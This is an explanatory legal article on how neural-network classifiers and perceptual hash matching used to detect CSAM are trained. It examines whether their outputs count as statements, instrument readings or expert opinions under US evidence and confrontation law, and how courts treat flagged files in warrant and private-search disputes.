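# Neural-network classifier results as legal evidence, and what must be disclosed about their training data

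## What a classifier produces and how evidence reaches a court

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email, or scans with and without tumours. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Their results are now used in legal cases, where a program may identify a face on a security recording, link a voice to a suspect, or mark a picture on a seized phone as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The FBI alone ran more than 390,000 facial recognition searches between 2011 and 2019, according to *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the scientific evidence manual that the Federal Judicial Center distributes to US federal judges. When one side relies on a classifier's result, the court has to decide whether it can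 be used as evidence and how much the other side may find out about how the program was trained.

### From labelled examples to a flag

*Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) describes a Polish detector developed with NASK-Dyżurnet, a hotline to which internet users report illegal content. Hotline experts labelled the reported images, and the researchers used those labels to form three categories (sexual activity, sexual posing and neutral), with 7,688 fully annotated images spread fairly evenly among them. The network assesses only whether an image is sexually explicit. The complete system needs a second model to estimate whether anyone in the picture is a minor.

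An expert might label an image "neutral", one of three possible categories. A computer stores that image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network consists of layers of calculating units called nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, and passes a result to the next layer if the sum is large enough. The last layer has one node per category, and its outputs are converted into three scores that add up to 1. Before training, the scores are little better than guesses, so "neutral" might get 0.2.

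Training consists of correcting such guesses. A formula called the loss measures how wrong each guess is. Under a common choice, cross-entropy, the loss on one image is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the score the network gave to the correct label. A score of 0.2 produces a loss of 1.61, and a score of 0.9 a loss of 0.11. The training software works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight in the network would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this many times with other images. The Polish team averaged two losses, one for the three categories and one for the split between explicit and not explicit. They also started from weights that an earlier network had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, so part of what the detector learned came from pictures unrelated to the hotline.

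Training produces a file of weights, which was 208 megabytes in the design that the team preferred. People chose the categories, the examples, the layout of the network and the loss, but the training procedure set the weights, so nobody wrote the rule that the detector applies. An early version wrongly flagged ordinary photographs of people eating, close-ups of hands, and scenes with a bed in them, because the training set held too few neutral pictures. The researchers found this pattern by examining the mistakes rather than the weights, and those errors went away once they added everyday photographs. People call neural networks "black boxes" because it is hard to tell from the weights how they reach a result. Baker and Hobart warn that engineers may be unable to say with certainty which factors counted towards a result, although they also point to methods that help, such as altering an input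 to see which changes would reverse the output.

To measure how often a classifier errs, engineers need labelled images that it has not learned from. Baker and Hobart describe dividing the images into training data, a second portion for adjusting the settings, which engineers call validation data, and test data for the final check. Validation data is easily confused with a validation study, which tests the system on cases with known answers and is meant to show how well it works for a stated use. If the same images appear in both the training and test data, the results look better than they should. Gutfeter and colleagues therefore removed near-duplicates, which were often the same people in different clothes or stills from one video. They then trained the classifier and measured its results ten times, each time holding back about a fifth of the images from training.

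One version of their network correctly classified 90.17 percent of the hotline's images and 99.20 percent of a set of everyday photographs. Much of that gap is probably due to the images, since nearly half of the hotline's neutral ones contained nudity or soft erotica. An accuracy figure depends on both the network and the test set, so it means little if the test set is unknown. The Polish team also did not reserve a third portion of the hotline's images, so it used the same held-back images to choose between designs and to measure the accuracy of the chosen one, which tends to inflate the result slightly.

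After training, a new image passes through the network in the same way, and the weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it. If a picture from a suspect's phone scores 0.83 for "explicit", whether the program flags it depends on the threshold, the cut-off that the operator has chosen. The picture is flagged at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.90. A lower threshold flags more illegal images but also more innocent ones. Commercial CSAM detectors produce similar outputs. Hive's product page, *CSAM Detection*, describes three categories (CSAM, pornography and benign) and a risk score to speed up human decisions. Thorn (2024), a US nonprofit that builds such tools, writes that its models predict the likelihood that a file contains CSAM. Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt's guide for judges, *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (2023), makes the same point in a heading,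 "AI predicts; it does not conclude." A score of 0.83 does not necessarily mean an 83 percent chance of being right, which depends on how well the scores have matched the truth in testing.

### Hash matching

Many of the automatic flags in CSAM cases come from hash matching, not from a classifier. Hash matching recognises known files and does not assess new content. A hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a file, something like a fingerprint. Organisations with legal authority to hold CSAM calculate hashes of images that their staff have confirmed as illegal. They share the list of hashes with technology companies, which compare it with the hashes of what their users upload.

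With an ordinary hash, any change to an image changes the result, so a slightly cropped copy no longer matches the list. CSAM systems use perceptual hashes, which tolerate small alterations. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best known of them, still matches a picture after resizing, cropping or colour adjustments, according to *CaseLinker* (2026). This tolerance also means that two unrelated files will occasionally match. In *The Present and Future of Detecting Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the content moderation firm Unitary describes a video of three people by a river that matched one of somebody unpacking a sandwich from a shoebox.

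The larger limitation of hash matching is that a hash list covers only material somebody has already found. *Understanding CSAM detection*, from the Technology Coalition, an industry body, states that hash matching does not identify "never-before-hashed" material, so companies may also run classifiers. *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022) states that about 90 percent of the imagery Google reported matched earlier finds, and that Google used a classifier to look for new material.

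A court has different things to examine for a hash match and a classifier flag. A hash match relies on a person having looked at that image, or a near copy of it, and decided that it was illegal. The parties can argue about whether that person was right and whether the match is genuine. When a classifier flags a new image, nobody has yet looked at it, and the flag relies on the labels people gave to other images in the training data. Company statistics often combine the two techniques. Brooks (2026), in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, reports that automated detection, including both hash matching and machine learning, accounted for 99.57 percent of the content that Google reported in the second half of 2025. A lawyer who reads "automated detection" in a case file still has to ask which technique was used.

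### From lead to verdict

A flag starts out as an investigative lead. According to Jasper, a trained reviewer at Google confirms each newly flagged image before the company reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. NCMEC evaluates the report and may pass it to the police, who need valid legal process to get more information from Google. The reports now also include a second kind of classifier result. According to Brooks, Google tagged roughly 50,000 files as likely AI-generated in one month to give investigators context, without making a final determination of whether the abuse was real.

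If the lead looks promising, the police may ask a judge for a warrant to search a home or a device. The judge usually decides from the police's written account alone, before the suspect knows of the request, and requires much less than proof of guilt. Investigators may use a classifier again after the search. A task force in Wyoming, for example, uses Google's tool alongside open-source models to sort the contents of devices so that investigators can find victims sooner. Often an investigator then looks at the picture and the prosecution shows the court the picture itself, so the classifier's score is not needed. The score is more likely to matter at trial when the file no longer exists, or when the dispute is about something people cannot reliably judge by looking or listening, such as whose voice is on a recording or whether an image is synthetic.

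Before trial, each side must give the other certain material so that it can prepare. This process is called disclosure, or discovery in the United States, and in criminal cases the duty falls mainly on the prosecution. A defence lawyer facing a classifier result might ask for the program version, the score, the threshold, the test results and the training data. If the parties disagree, the judge decides how much of this to allow.

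The party that offers a piece of evidence is its proponent, and the party that resists it is the opponent. In a criminal case these are usually the prosecution and the defendant, but the roles depend on who offers each item. For example, a defendant might offer a "likely AI-generated" result to argue that an image shows no real child, which would make the prosecution the opponent.

Next the judge rules on admissibility, or whether the fact-finder may consider the evidence at all. In US federal courts, *Rule 104. Preliminary Questions* gives this decision to the judge, who may consider material that the jury could not see, except privileged communications. But when evidence is relevant only if some other fact is true, for instance that the file the classifier scored came from the defendant's phone, the proponent needs only enough proof for a reasonable jury to find that fact. Both provisions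 may change. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments for the federal courts, recommended revisions to them for public comment.

After a court admits a classifier's result, the jury still decides its weight, which is how much the evidence should count. The opponent can argue that the developer tested the classifier on the wrong kind of image or that the operator set the threshold too low, and the jury may give the result no weight.

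This division of labour makes most sense where a jury finds the facts, as it often does in serious criminal trials in the United States, England and Canada, because the judge's ruling keeps weak evidence away from people who might give it too much credit. Germany has no such juries. Professional judges, in many cases sitting with lay judges, find the facts and decide according to their free conviction on the evidence at trial. *Basic Concepts of German Criminal Procedure* (2011) gives the German term for this, *freie Überzeugung*, and its French counterpart, *intime conviction*. "Free" means that no fixed rule sets how much a type of evidence counts. The judges must still evaluate it rationally, and the court, rather than a party with a burden of proof, has the duty to establish the truth. Because the same people screen the evidence and hear about the classifier, much of what American lawyers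 argue under admissibility becomes, in Germany, an argument about weight.

### Proof and disclosure

A classifier's output may be a good lead but not be usable as proof. A wrong flag wastes an investigator's time, but a court that relies on it may convict an innocent person. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) names two problems that AI poses for the law of evidence, which are fake audio and video, and machine output that would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a human expert had given it. Rule 702 is the federal rule that requires the proponent of expert testimony to show that it is reliable. A classifier result closely fits the second description. An expert who called an image explicit would have to explain how she reached that view and answer questions about it, but a classifier's score of 0.83 comes with no explanation, and a lawyer cannot cross-examine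 the classifier.

The proponent may have to disclose how the system was trained. The Polish detector's trouble with food and beds came from its training set, and an opponent who saw only the score for one picture could not have discovered it. But developers may want to protect trade secrets or the privacy of the people in their data. Baker and Hobart leave judges to decide in each case "just how wide to open the door" to questions about datasets and design.

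With most classifiers, a judge can manage this conflict by letting an expert inspect the data under a confidentiality order. This is harder with CSAM detectors because the training data is itself contraband. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that possessing it is a crime in the United States and in England and Wales. According to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), police and reporting hotlines may lawfully have access to the material or train on it, AI developers may do so only in narrow circumstances, and the public may not. The paper also attributes the lack of a standard test set to these restrictions. Even a detector's developers may never see its training data. Gutfeter and colleagues ran their programs on an isolated server, received only aggregate results for the illegal images, and had to assume that some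 of the labels were wrong. When they trained the network only on lawful images, consisting of adult pornography and everyday photographs, its accuracy on the hotline's images fell from 89.57 to 70.99 percent. A defence expert who asks to see the training data may therefore be asking for files that the prosecution cannot simply copy and that the developer has never looked at.

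## Whether the output is a statement, an instrument reading or an expert opinion

American evidence law has no settled category for a classifier's output, so lawyers argue about which existing category fits. Suppose a program gives a picture a score of 0.83 for "explicit". If that score is a statement, the party offering it has to overcome the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered as true. In a criminal case, the prosecution may also have to satisfy the Confrontation Clause of the US Constitution, which gives the accused the right to face and cross-examine the witnesses against him. If the score is an instrument reading, like a temperature, neither rule applies and the party offering it only has to authenticate it. If it is an expert opinion, the judge must find it reliable before the jury hears it.

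Whether the output counts as a statement, an instrument reading or an opinion therefore affects who has to come to court. A prosecutor who offers a statement may have to produce the person who made it, and one who offers an opinion usually needs an expert. For a reading, a signed certificate may be enough.

### The argument that machines make no statements

The best-known version of this argument comes from the prosecution of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom Border Patrol agents arrested near the Mexican border one night in January 2003. Prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally, but he testified that he had still been in Mexico and that the agents must have strayed across the line. One agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a handheld GPS device. The prosecution showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack, labelled with those coordinates,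 clearly north of the border. No witness explained how the tack had got there, and the defence objected that both the image and the tack were hearsay.

Judge Kozinski (2015), in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, rejected the objection for the federal appeals court that covers the western states. A satellite image, like a photograph, shows a scene and asserts nothing. He found the tack more difficult, because a labelled marker does assert that something is at that spot. If a user had placed it by hand, it would have been "classic hearsay", like an X on a paper map with the label "hidden treasure". The judges therefore typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves. They got an identical tack, which satisfied them that the program had placed it. The rest of the argument has five steps:

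1. Hearsay consists of out-of-court statements that a party offers to prove the truth of what they assert.
2. Under Rule 801(a) of the federal evidence rules, a statement is an assertion by a person.
3. A person typed in the coordinates, but the program worked out where the tack belonged and labelled it without human help.
4. The tack is therefore not a statement, and so it is not hearsay.
5. The Confrontation Clause does not cover evidence that is not hearsay, so the trial court did not violate it by admitting the tack.

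Kozinski cited five other federal appeals courts that had also held that machine statements are not hearsay. He accepted that the tack made an assertion and held only that no person had made it. This second step depends entirely on the wording of the rule, so rule makers could reverse the result by changing the definition.

The third step works well for a tack, because the only human contribution was a set of coordinates, and the defence lawyer cross-examined the agent about whether she had recorded them accurately. A classifier involves much more human judgment, since people chose its categories, labelled its training images and set its threshold. But none of those people looked at the defendant's picture, so it is hard to name anyone who asserted that it was explicit. Under Kozinski's reasoning, a classifier's flag, like the tack, is probably not hearsay.

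The fifth step is less secure because it relies on the word "person" in Rule 801, a rule of evidence, whereas the right to confront witnesses comes from the Constitution. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a case about a human laboratory analyst, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let evidence rules control whether the prosecution had used a statement for its truth. A court could still hold that only people can be "witnesses", but it would have to reach that conclusion by interpreting the Constitution rather than by citing Rule 801.

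New York's highest court took a different approach in a murder case. The state police laboratory had found mixtures of several people's DNA on the victim's shirt collar and forearm and on the amplifier cord used to strangle him. Its analysts disregarded faint signals and could not calculate any probability for the cord. For the back of the collar, they calculated a 1 in 1,088 probability that an unrelated person had contributed DNA. The laboratory's data then went to the company Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele also uses the faint signals. TrueAllele calculated that the defendant, John Wakefield, was 170 quintillion times more likely than an unrelated Black person to have contributed to the DNA on the back of the collar. For the cord, the figure was 5.88 billion.

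Wakefield argued that the TrueAllele program had done an analyst's work, which made its source code the declarant, the legal term for whoever makes a statement. In *People v Wakefield*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) accepted part of this argument. She found that the report was "testimonial" (roughly, created to serve as evidence) because Cybergenetics had prepared it at the prosecution's request for a pending case. But she held that source code cannot be a declarant because it "is not an entity that can be cross-examined". Wakefield had been able to question Mark Perlin, who developed the program, and the laboratory analyst who produced the DNA data. DiFiore added that TrueAllele ran only after an analyst had reviewed the data and set its parameters.

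One could reply to her that Wakefield's complaint was precisely that he could not question the code that had produced the numbers. But code cannot be cross-examined, even under a court order. In practice, he wanted his experts to read the code, and the court treated that as a disclosure issue.

The two decisions would have different consequences for a CSAM detector. Under Kozinski's approach, the accused has no confrontation claim against the detector's output because no human made the statement. Under DiFiore's, a report made for a prosecution is testimonial even if software produced most of it, and the accused can demand that a human witness answer for it. A tool that police run on a seized phone to prepare for trial resembles TrueAllele in this respect, while a company's routine scan of uploads, before anyone is a suspect, resembles it less.

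Judge Jenny Rivera agreed that Wakefield's conviction should stand, because the other evidence was overwhelming, but she described TrueAllele as eliminating "all but the most rudimentary" human participation. If she was right, DiFiore's solution depends heavily on a witness like Perlin, who designed the mathematics and could explain it. The developer of a neural network can explain how the training worked but may not be able to say why a particular picture scored 0.83.

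### How a machine can mislead without lying

A common reason for excluding hearsay is that the absent speaker might be lying, confused or mistaken, and the jury cannot watch a lawyer cross-examine them. Roth (2017) argues in *Machine Testimony* that some machine evidence also depends on the credibility of its source, even though a device such as a thermometer cannot lie. She describes three "black box dangers", each with possible human or machine causes, that can lead a jury to a false inference.

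Roth calls the first danger falsehood by design. A company that markets a detector by the number of illegal files it finds might set the threshold so low that a flag means very little. The second is inarticulateness, where the output is unclear or incomplete. A juror may read a score of 0.83 as an 83 percent chance of guilt. The third is analytical error. The Polish detector flagged pictures of food and beds, although nobody had lied and the program had applied its weights correctly.

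These dangers do not undermine Kozinski's definition of a statement, but they weaken the idea that a machine output is safe because it is not a statement. Jurors can judge for themselves what a satellite photograph shows, but when they are given a score and the picture behind it no longer exists, they have to trust the source or reject it.

This does not mean that software should count as a person. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth groups machine output with information conveyed by animals and statements by absent people. She argues that evidence law gives parties too few ways to challenge sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. On that view, treating a classifier as a "witness" would help little unless the opponent could also test it.

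### Whether the labellers are unseen witnesses

The people who labelled a classifier's training images might be witnesses even if the classifier is not. *Smith v. Arizona* is the best guide to this question. Police searching a property found Jason Smith in a shed with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state crime laboratory, tested eight items and recorded her methods and results. She left the laboratory before the trial, and the prosecution called another analyst, Greggory Longoni, who had taken no part in the testing. He told the jury what she had recorded and then offered his "independent opinion", which matched her conclusions. The Arizona appeals court allowed this on the theory that her records only explained the basis of his opinion.

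The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that theory. Longoni's opinion had value only if Rast had done the tests and got the results she wrote down, so the prosecution had used her statements for their truth. The Confrontation Clause covers only statements that are also testimonial, and the Court sent that question back to Arizona with some guidance on how to identify a record's primary purpose. Notes that an analyst makes mainly for laboratory accreditation, for internal quality control or as a reminder to herself may not be testimonial.

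Like Rast's notes, training labels are written assertions by people who will not be at the trial. The prosecution also depends on the labels being mostly true, since a network trained on false labels would produce worthless scores. But no single label has much effect on the network. One wrong label among the Polish team's 7,688 images would hardly have changed the detector, whereas the case against Smith would have collapsed if Rast had invented her results. An expert who testifies about a classifier is also unlikely to read its labels to the jury.

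In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules discussed a survey of lower courts and found them split on whether *Smith* bars an expert from relying on a testimonial report that she does not disclose. Most seem to hold that it does. The committee expects the Supreme Court to take up the question soon and has put off any change to the rule on experts' sources.

Even under that majority view, the labellers would matter only if their labels were testimonial, and most probably are not. In a footnote, the Supreme Court observed that the books, journals, surveys and scientific studies on which experts ordinarily rely raise no serious confrontation issue, because people generally do not prepare them for use as evidence. Someone who labels images to build a general detector is in a similar position, and knows nothing about the future defendant or his files. The answer is less clear if a police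 unit labels images to build a tool for prosecutions, although even then the labellers are not accusing anyone in particular.

The justices also disagree about the test. Justice Thomas would limit the right to formal materials such as affidavits and depositions, which would leave out entries in a training database. Justice Gorsuch doubts that purpose should matter and raised, as one alternative, the idea that a "witness" might be anyone who furnishes evidence. That reading would be much better for a defendant who wanted to question the labellers.

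Other people in the process look more like Rast. If the prosecution offers a hash match to prove what a deleted file showed, it relies on an absent person's assertion about that image or a near copy of it. The same applies to a company reviewer who looked at the defendant's upload and recorded that it was CSAM. Whether the accused can insist on questioning either person would depend on why that person made the entry, for example to remove material from a platform or to assist the police. A hash match may raise a harder confrontation problem than a neural network's flag, even though it seems simpler and more mechanical.

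Coleman (2026) points out in *Human Confrontation* that the Supreme Court has never ruled on statements from an automated system. The closest it has come is a 2011 concurrence in which Justice Sotomayor left open whether prosecutors could introduce "raw data generated by a machine" together with an expert's testimony. Coleman argues that some automated output should count as testimonial, especially where the authorities have replaced human analysts with machines. Otherwise, the state could avoid the right of confrontation by automating its laboratories.

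Coleman would then require a "proximate witness", a live person closely enough connected to the system to answer for it. Courts would choose this person based on involvement, knowledge, representativeness and responsibility, and would exclude the output if nobody qualified. Coleman considers disclosure of the code insufficient because the right also protects the dignity of the accused, who should be able to face a human accuser. For a CSAM detector, the witness might be an examiner who checked the result or an engineer responsible for the system. Such a person might satisfy the interest in dignity but be unable to explain the score, so Coleman mentions that the prosecution could also be required to produce the machine. Some scholars whom Coleman cites think it would be a mistake to call an algorithm's output testimony. Others would let the defence examine the code and experiment with the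 program.

### What authentication requires

Some practitioners would treat AI output as an instrument reading. Polenberg (2026), a commercial litigator responding to the committee's draft rule on AI evidence, argues in *Public Comment on Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* that machines generate data and do not perceive events, form beliefs or make assertions. Courts already handle radar, breath tests and polygraphs without treating the device as a witness. They also admit eyewitness identifications despite decades of research on how often memory fails, and Polenberg sees no reason to be stricter with software.

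Neither the polygraph comparison nor the eyewitness comparison is entirely reassuring. As Polenberg acknowledges, many jurisdictions exclude polygraph results as a matter of policy, so calling them data has not been enough to get them before a jury. A lawyer can ask an eyewitness about the lighting and the distance, but answering the equivalent questions about a classifier requires an expert or access to the system.

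If a classifier's result is a reading, the proponent must authenticate it under Rule 901. The standard is low, because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that the item is what the proponent claims, for example that a particular version of a detector produced this score from this file. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the proponent can meet it by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". In *Lizarraga-Tirado*, Kozinski suggested that a Google Earth programmer or a witness who often works with the program could provide this evidence. A judge could also take judicial notice of the program's reliability without any witness. The prosecution did not have to authenticate the program's output in that case because the defendant had not raised an authentication objection.

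Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing, rather than testify in person, that an electronic process generated the record and produces accurate results. An engineer at the company that runs a detector might sign such a certificate. The committee's note to its draft rule on AI evidence says that the certificate establishes only authenticity, and the opponent can still object that the information is unreliable.

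The phrase "accurate result" has caused confusion because authenticity and accuracy are different. A printout can be the genuine output of a very bad classifier. Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, has argued that Rule 901(b)(9) is therefore in the wrong place and that the committee should repeal it. The committee's reporter, who prepares its research and drafts, agreed that the rule mixes up the two questions but worried that repeal would create problems for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

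A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, tested that worry by searching two commercial legal databases for federal opinions from January 1, 2020 to April 1, 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. It found only nineteen, twelve civil and seven criminal. The proponent had relied on the rule in just two. In ten of the other seventeen, courts still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. The most common alternative to the rule was testimony from someone with knowledge of the item. Nearly all the opinions involved phones, computers, GPS devices or similar electronics, and none involved scales or blood pressure machines. Only one involved AI, in the form of a system that had allegedly decrypted and organised messages.

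The essay acknowledges that nineteen opinions are weak evidence of how often lawyers use a rule, because judges rarely write about evidence that nobody disputes. The opinions are stronger evidence of confusion among judges. One appeals court considered whether a witness had shown that an Apple AirTag was accurate, although the objection was about authentication. A trial court in Mississippi rejected certificates for data from a UPS truck because they did not address the system's accuracy. Another, in Louisiana, relied on Kozinski's remark that a proponent would have to establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy", although the exhibits were only screenshots of a roof.

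These rulings mean that treating a score as an instrument reading does not always make it easy to admit. A proponent who expects to show only where the score came from may also have to prove that the detector works. Another judge may apply the low standard to both questions and let the jury hear a score with very little proof that it is reliable. The essay recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now because it gives courts at least some check on digital evidence that comes from neither AI nor an expert.

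### The proposal to treat AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay on which Kozinski relied to cover statements by AI. Courts would then use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which output to admit. The abstract of his forthcoming Harvard Law Review article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), identifies a gap in the current rules when a non-expert witness reports what an AI system "told" them. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator, although the hearsay rule would apply if the officer's source had been another person.

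The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considers hearsay law probably inapplicable, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection to Bellin's proposal is weaker than it appears, because the hearsay rule still applies to the statements of dead people, who can't be cross-examined either. When cross-examination is impossible, the rule excludes the statement unless an exception covers it, which is the protection Bellin wants against the officer with the chatbot.

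The hearsay exceptions are a bigger difficulty. Most of them assume a human speaker, according to a post on the Haub Advocacy blog, from Pace University's law school. Courts may admit an excited utterance, for instance, because a person in shock has little opportunity to invent a story, but that reasoning does not apply to software. The more promising exceptions are those for routine business records and, under Rule 807, for other statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. A judge applying Rule 807 to a classifier would presumably want test results and error rates, just as they would from an expert. Bellin's approach would then require much the same evidence of reliability, but it would start by presuming the output inadmissible.

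The change would not settle whether the Confrontation Clause covers a classifier's score. If classifying evidence as "not hearsay" under the evidence rules cannot narrow the Clause, then classifying a score as hearsay presumably does not extend the Clause to it.

### A thermometer, a breath tester, a face match and a CSAM flag

The committee's comparison with a human expert works for most classifiers but needs a qualification. A nurse who judges a fever by touch is giving an opinion, yet nobody thinks a thermometer does. Temperature has an agreed scale, and anyone who doubts the thermometer can check it against another. Its reading therefore needs little more than a witness who saw the number. If the nurse wrote the number down and did not come to court, the hearsay problem would concern her note.

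A breath tester also measures a physical quantity, and a technician can check it with a sample of known alcohol content. But someone must still connect the number to the driver. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem involving a blood test in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011). As DiFiore recounts, the analyst had certified not only a machine-generated number but also that the sample arrived intact, that the sample number matched the case and that he had followed the protocol. Those were the analyst's own statements, and the accused was entitled to question the analyst himself. A breath test printout can likewise combine a reading with an operator's statements.

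A face-matching program compares an unknown face with a collection of photographs and returns the closest ones with similarity scores. Two pictures either show the same person or they don't, but resemblance has no agreed unit, and another company's program may score the same pair differently. A human examiner making the same comparison would be giving an expert opinion. The committee illustrates the present gap with a facial recognition case in which the witness merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The match also depends on somebody's record that the photograph in the collection shows a particular man, and that record is a person's assertion even if the comparison is not.

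A CSAM flag is closer to an expert opinion than to a thermometer reading. Its categories are human judgments about what counts as sexual posing or how old someone looks, and the network learned them from other people's decisions. A technician has no physical standard against which to calibrate the score. An analyst who reached the same conclusion about an image the jury could not see would be giving an opinion, so the classifier's result should face a comparable test of reliability.

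A company's report to the authorities may contain all three kinds of evidence. The upload time, which a server logged automatically, is an instrument reading. The classifier's category is closest to an opinion, and a reviewer's note that she viewed the file and found it illegal is a statement. A lawyer who objects to the whole report may lose an objection that would have succeeded against one line of it.

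## Using a result to justify a search and using it to prove a case

Most classifier results are never offered at trial, so courts don't rule on their admissibility. Investigators use them to decide where to look, and prosecutors then rely on what the search turned up. In *United States v. Lowers*, Judge Thacker (2026) describes an investigation that began in September 2019, when Google's software flagged 156 files in a cloud storage account. More than a year later, police found over a thousand illegal images and videos on a flash drive and a hard drive in Nico Lowers's apartment. The charges concerned the material on those drives, not the files that Google had flagged.

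Even when a flagged file is part of the charge, people usually look at it. Judge Newsom recounts in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) that the prosecution showed the jury a limited number of the images and videos at Richard Brillhart's trial in Florida. The defence objected that they were too graphic, not that software had misjudged them.

### What a judge needs for a warrant

Police in the United States need probable cause to get a search warrant, meaning a fair probability that searching a particular place will find evidence of a crime. The Federal Rules of Evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply when a judge issues a warrant. A classifier result that is inadmissible at trial may therefore still justify a search.

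In May 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld a warrant based partly on hash matches, although no officer had downloaded or viewed the files. According to Devin's Digest's *5/26/26* (2026), which quotes the opinion, the court reasoned that requiring officers to view the files first would amount to requiring certainty. The court also relied on the names of the files that the suspect, Duane Lee Johnsen, was offering to other users of a file-sharing program.

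A flag alone may not be enough to justify searching a home. Microsoft and Google had reported images uploaded from Peter Braun's internet address, and a Wisconsin agent viewed them without a warrant and described them in his application to search the house. On appeal, the prosecution did not defend that viewing. It also conceded that a company's report alone does not establish probable cause to search the place linked to an internet address. The court disregarded the agent's descriptions and asked whether the rest of the application was enough, according to the opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026). It treated the companies much like informants, considering their past accuracy, the detail in their reports and how recent those reports were. One file was also named "pedomom-and-son", and in 2015 Braun's son had told a teacher that his father was chatting online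 with very young girls. Together, these facts justified the search.

The trial judge had reached the opposite result. He faulted the application for not discussing how reliable hash matching is, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025).

The comparison with informants suits a classifier quite well, since a judge can ask how often its earlier flags were correct. But a company's good record may come mostly from hash matches. The agent in Braun's case wrote that earlier information from providers had been accurate, but a judge could learn very little about a new classifier from that. An application that relies on a classifier should at least name the technique and give the share of the classifier's earlier flags that a person later confirmed.

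### Flagged files that nobody at the company opened

The main dispute in these cases is over what happens before the police apply for a warrant to search a home. An officer receives a flagged file through NCMEC and opens it without a warrant. The officer's description of the picture then goes into the application. If opening the file was an unlawful search, the defence can challenge everything that followed. Google alone sent 547,875 reports in 2020, according to Judge Pan (2026) in *United States v. Johnson*, so the question comes up often.

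The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a government search, but it does not restrict private companies. Under the private search doctrine, the police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they do not go beyond it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package and found white powder, and a federal agent examined it again. He needed no warrant because there was a "virtual certainty" that he would find nothing else of significance. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a shipment of films went to the wrong recipient, who read the explicit labels on the boxes but could not make out what the films showed. FBI agents then projected the films. They needed a warrant because this went further than the recipient's search.

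Federal appeals courts disagree about which of these cases a hash match resembles. In *United States v. Reddick* (5th Circuit, 2018) and *United States v. Miller* (6th Circuit, 2020), the courts treated the flagged file like the opened package. Henry Reddick had uploaded files to Microsoft's cloud storage, Microsoft's software matched them to known images, and a Texas detective opened them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky recounted that two images attached to an email in William Miller's Gmail account matched Google's list, and that Google sent an automatic report. According to the privacy group EPIC, that court relied on Google's description of its software to find it virtually certain that an employee had already viewed the images.

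Both appeals courts sided with the police. According to Newsom's summary, they reasoned that hash matching is so accurate that an officer who opens the file learns nothing new. The judges in Miller's case added that a computer checks pictures pixel by pixel, while most people comparing them do not.

The courts in *United States v. Wilson* (9th Circuit, 2021) and *United States v. Maher* (2nd Circuit, 2024) treated the flagged file like the films. Google had flagged four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails and reported them without anyone opening them. Judge Berzon (2021) vacated Wilson's conviction. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021) explains that the officer who opened the images went further than Google, because he learned exactly what each image showed, while Google's report gave only a general category.

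The police viewed a file that Ryan Maher had uploaded to his Google email account, and they did so without a warrant. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit held that this went beyond Google's own search. A Google employee had once looked at another person's copy of the image, but Maher still had an expectation of privacy in his own copy. The court accepted that the match between the two copies may well have given the police probable cause, but held that they should have used it to ask for a warrant.

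The two sides disagree about whether a private search exposes the information in a picture or only the particular container that was opened. On the first view, anyone who has viewed an identical copy has already exposed the information, but on the second, it matters that nobody at Google had opened Wilson's or Maher's files. Thacker took the second view for the 4th Circuit in March 2026, comparing a digital file with a sealed envelope, which officers need a warrant to open unless an exception applies, however sure they are about what is inside. Newsom took the first view for the 11th Circuit in July. He argued that a hash differs from the labels on the film boxes because a program calculates it from the file's contents. His argument fits the words "virtual certainty" in *Jacobsen*, but in that case the FedEx employees had opened the same package that the agent examined.

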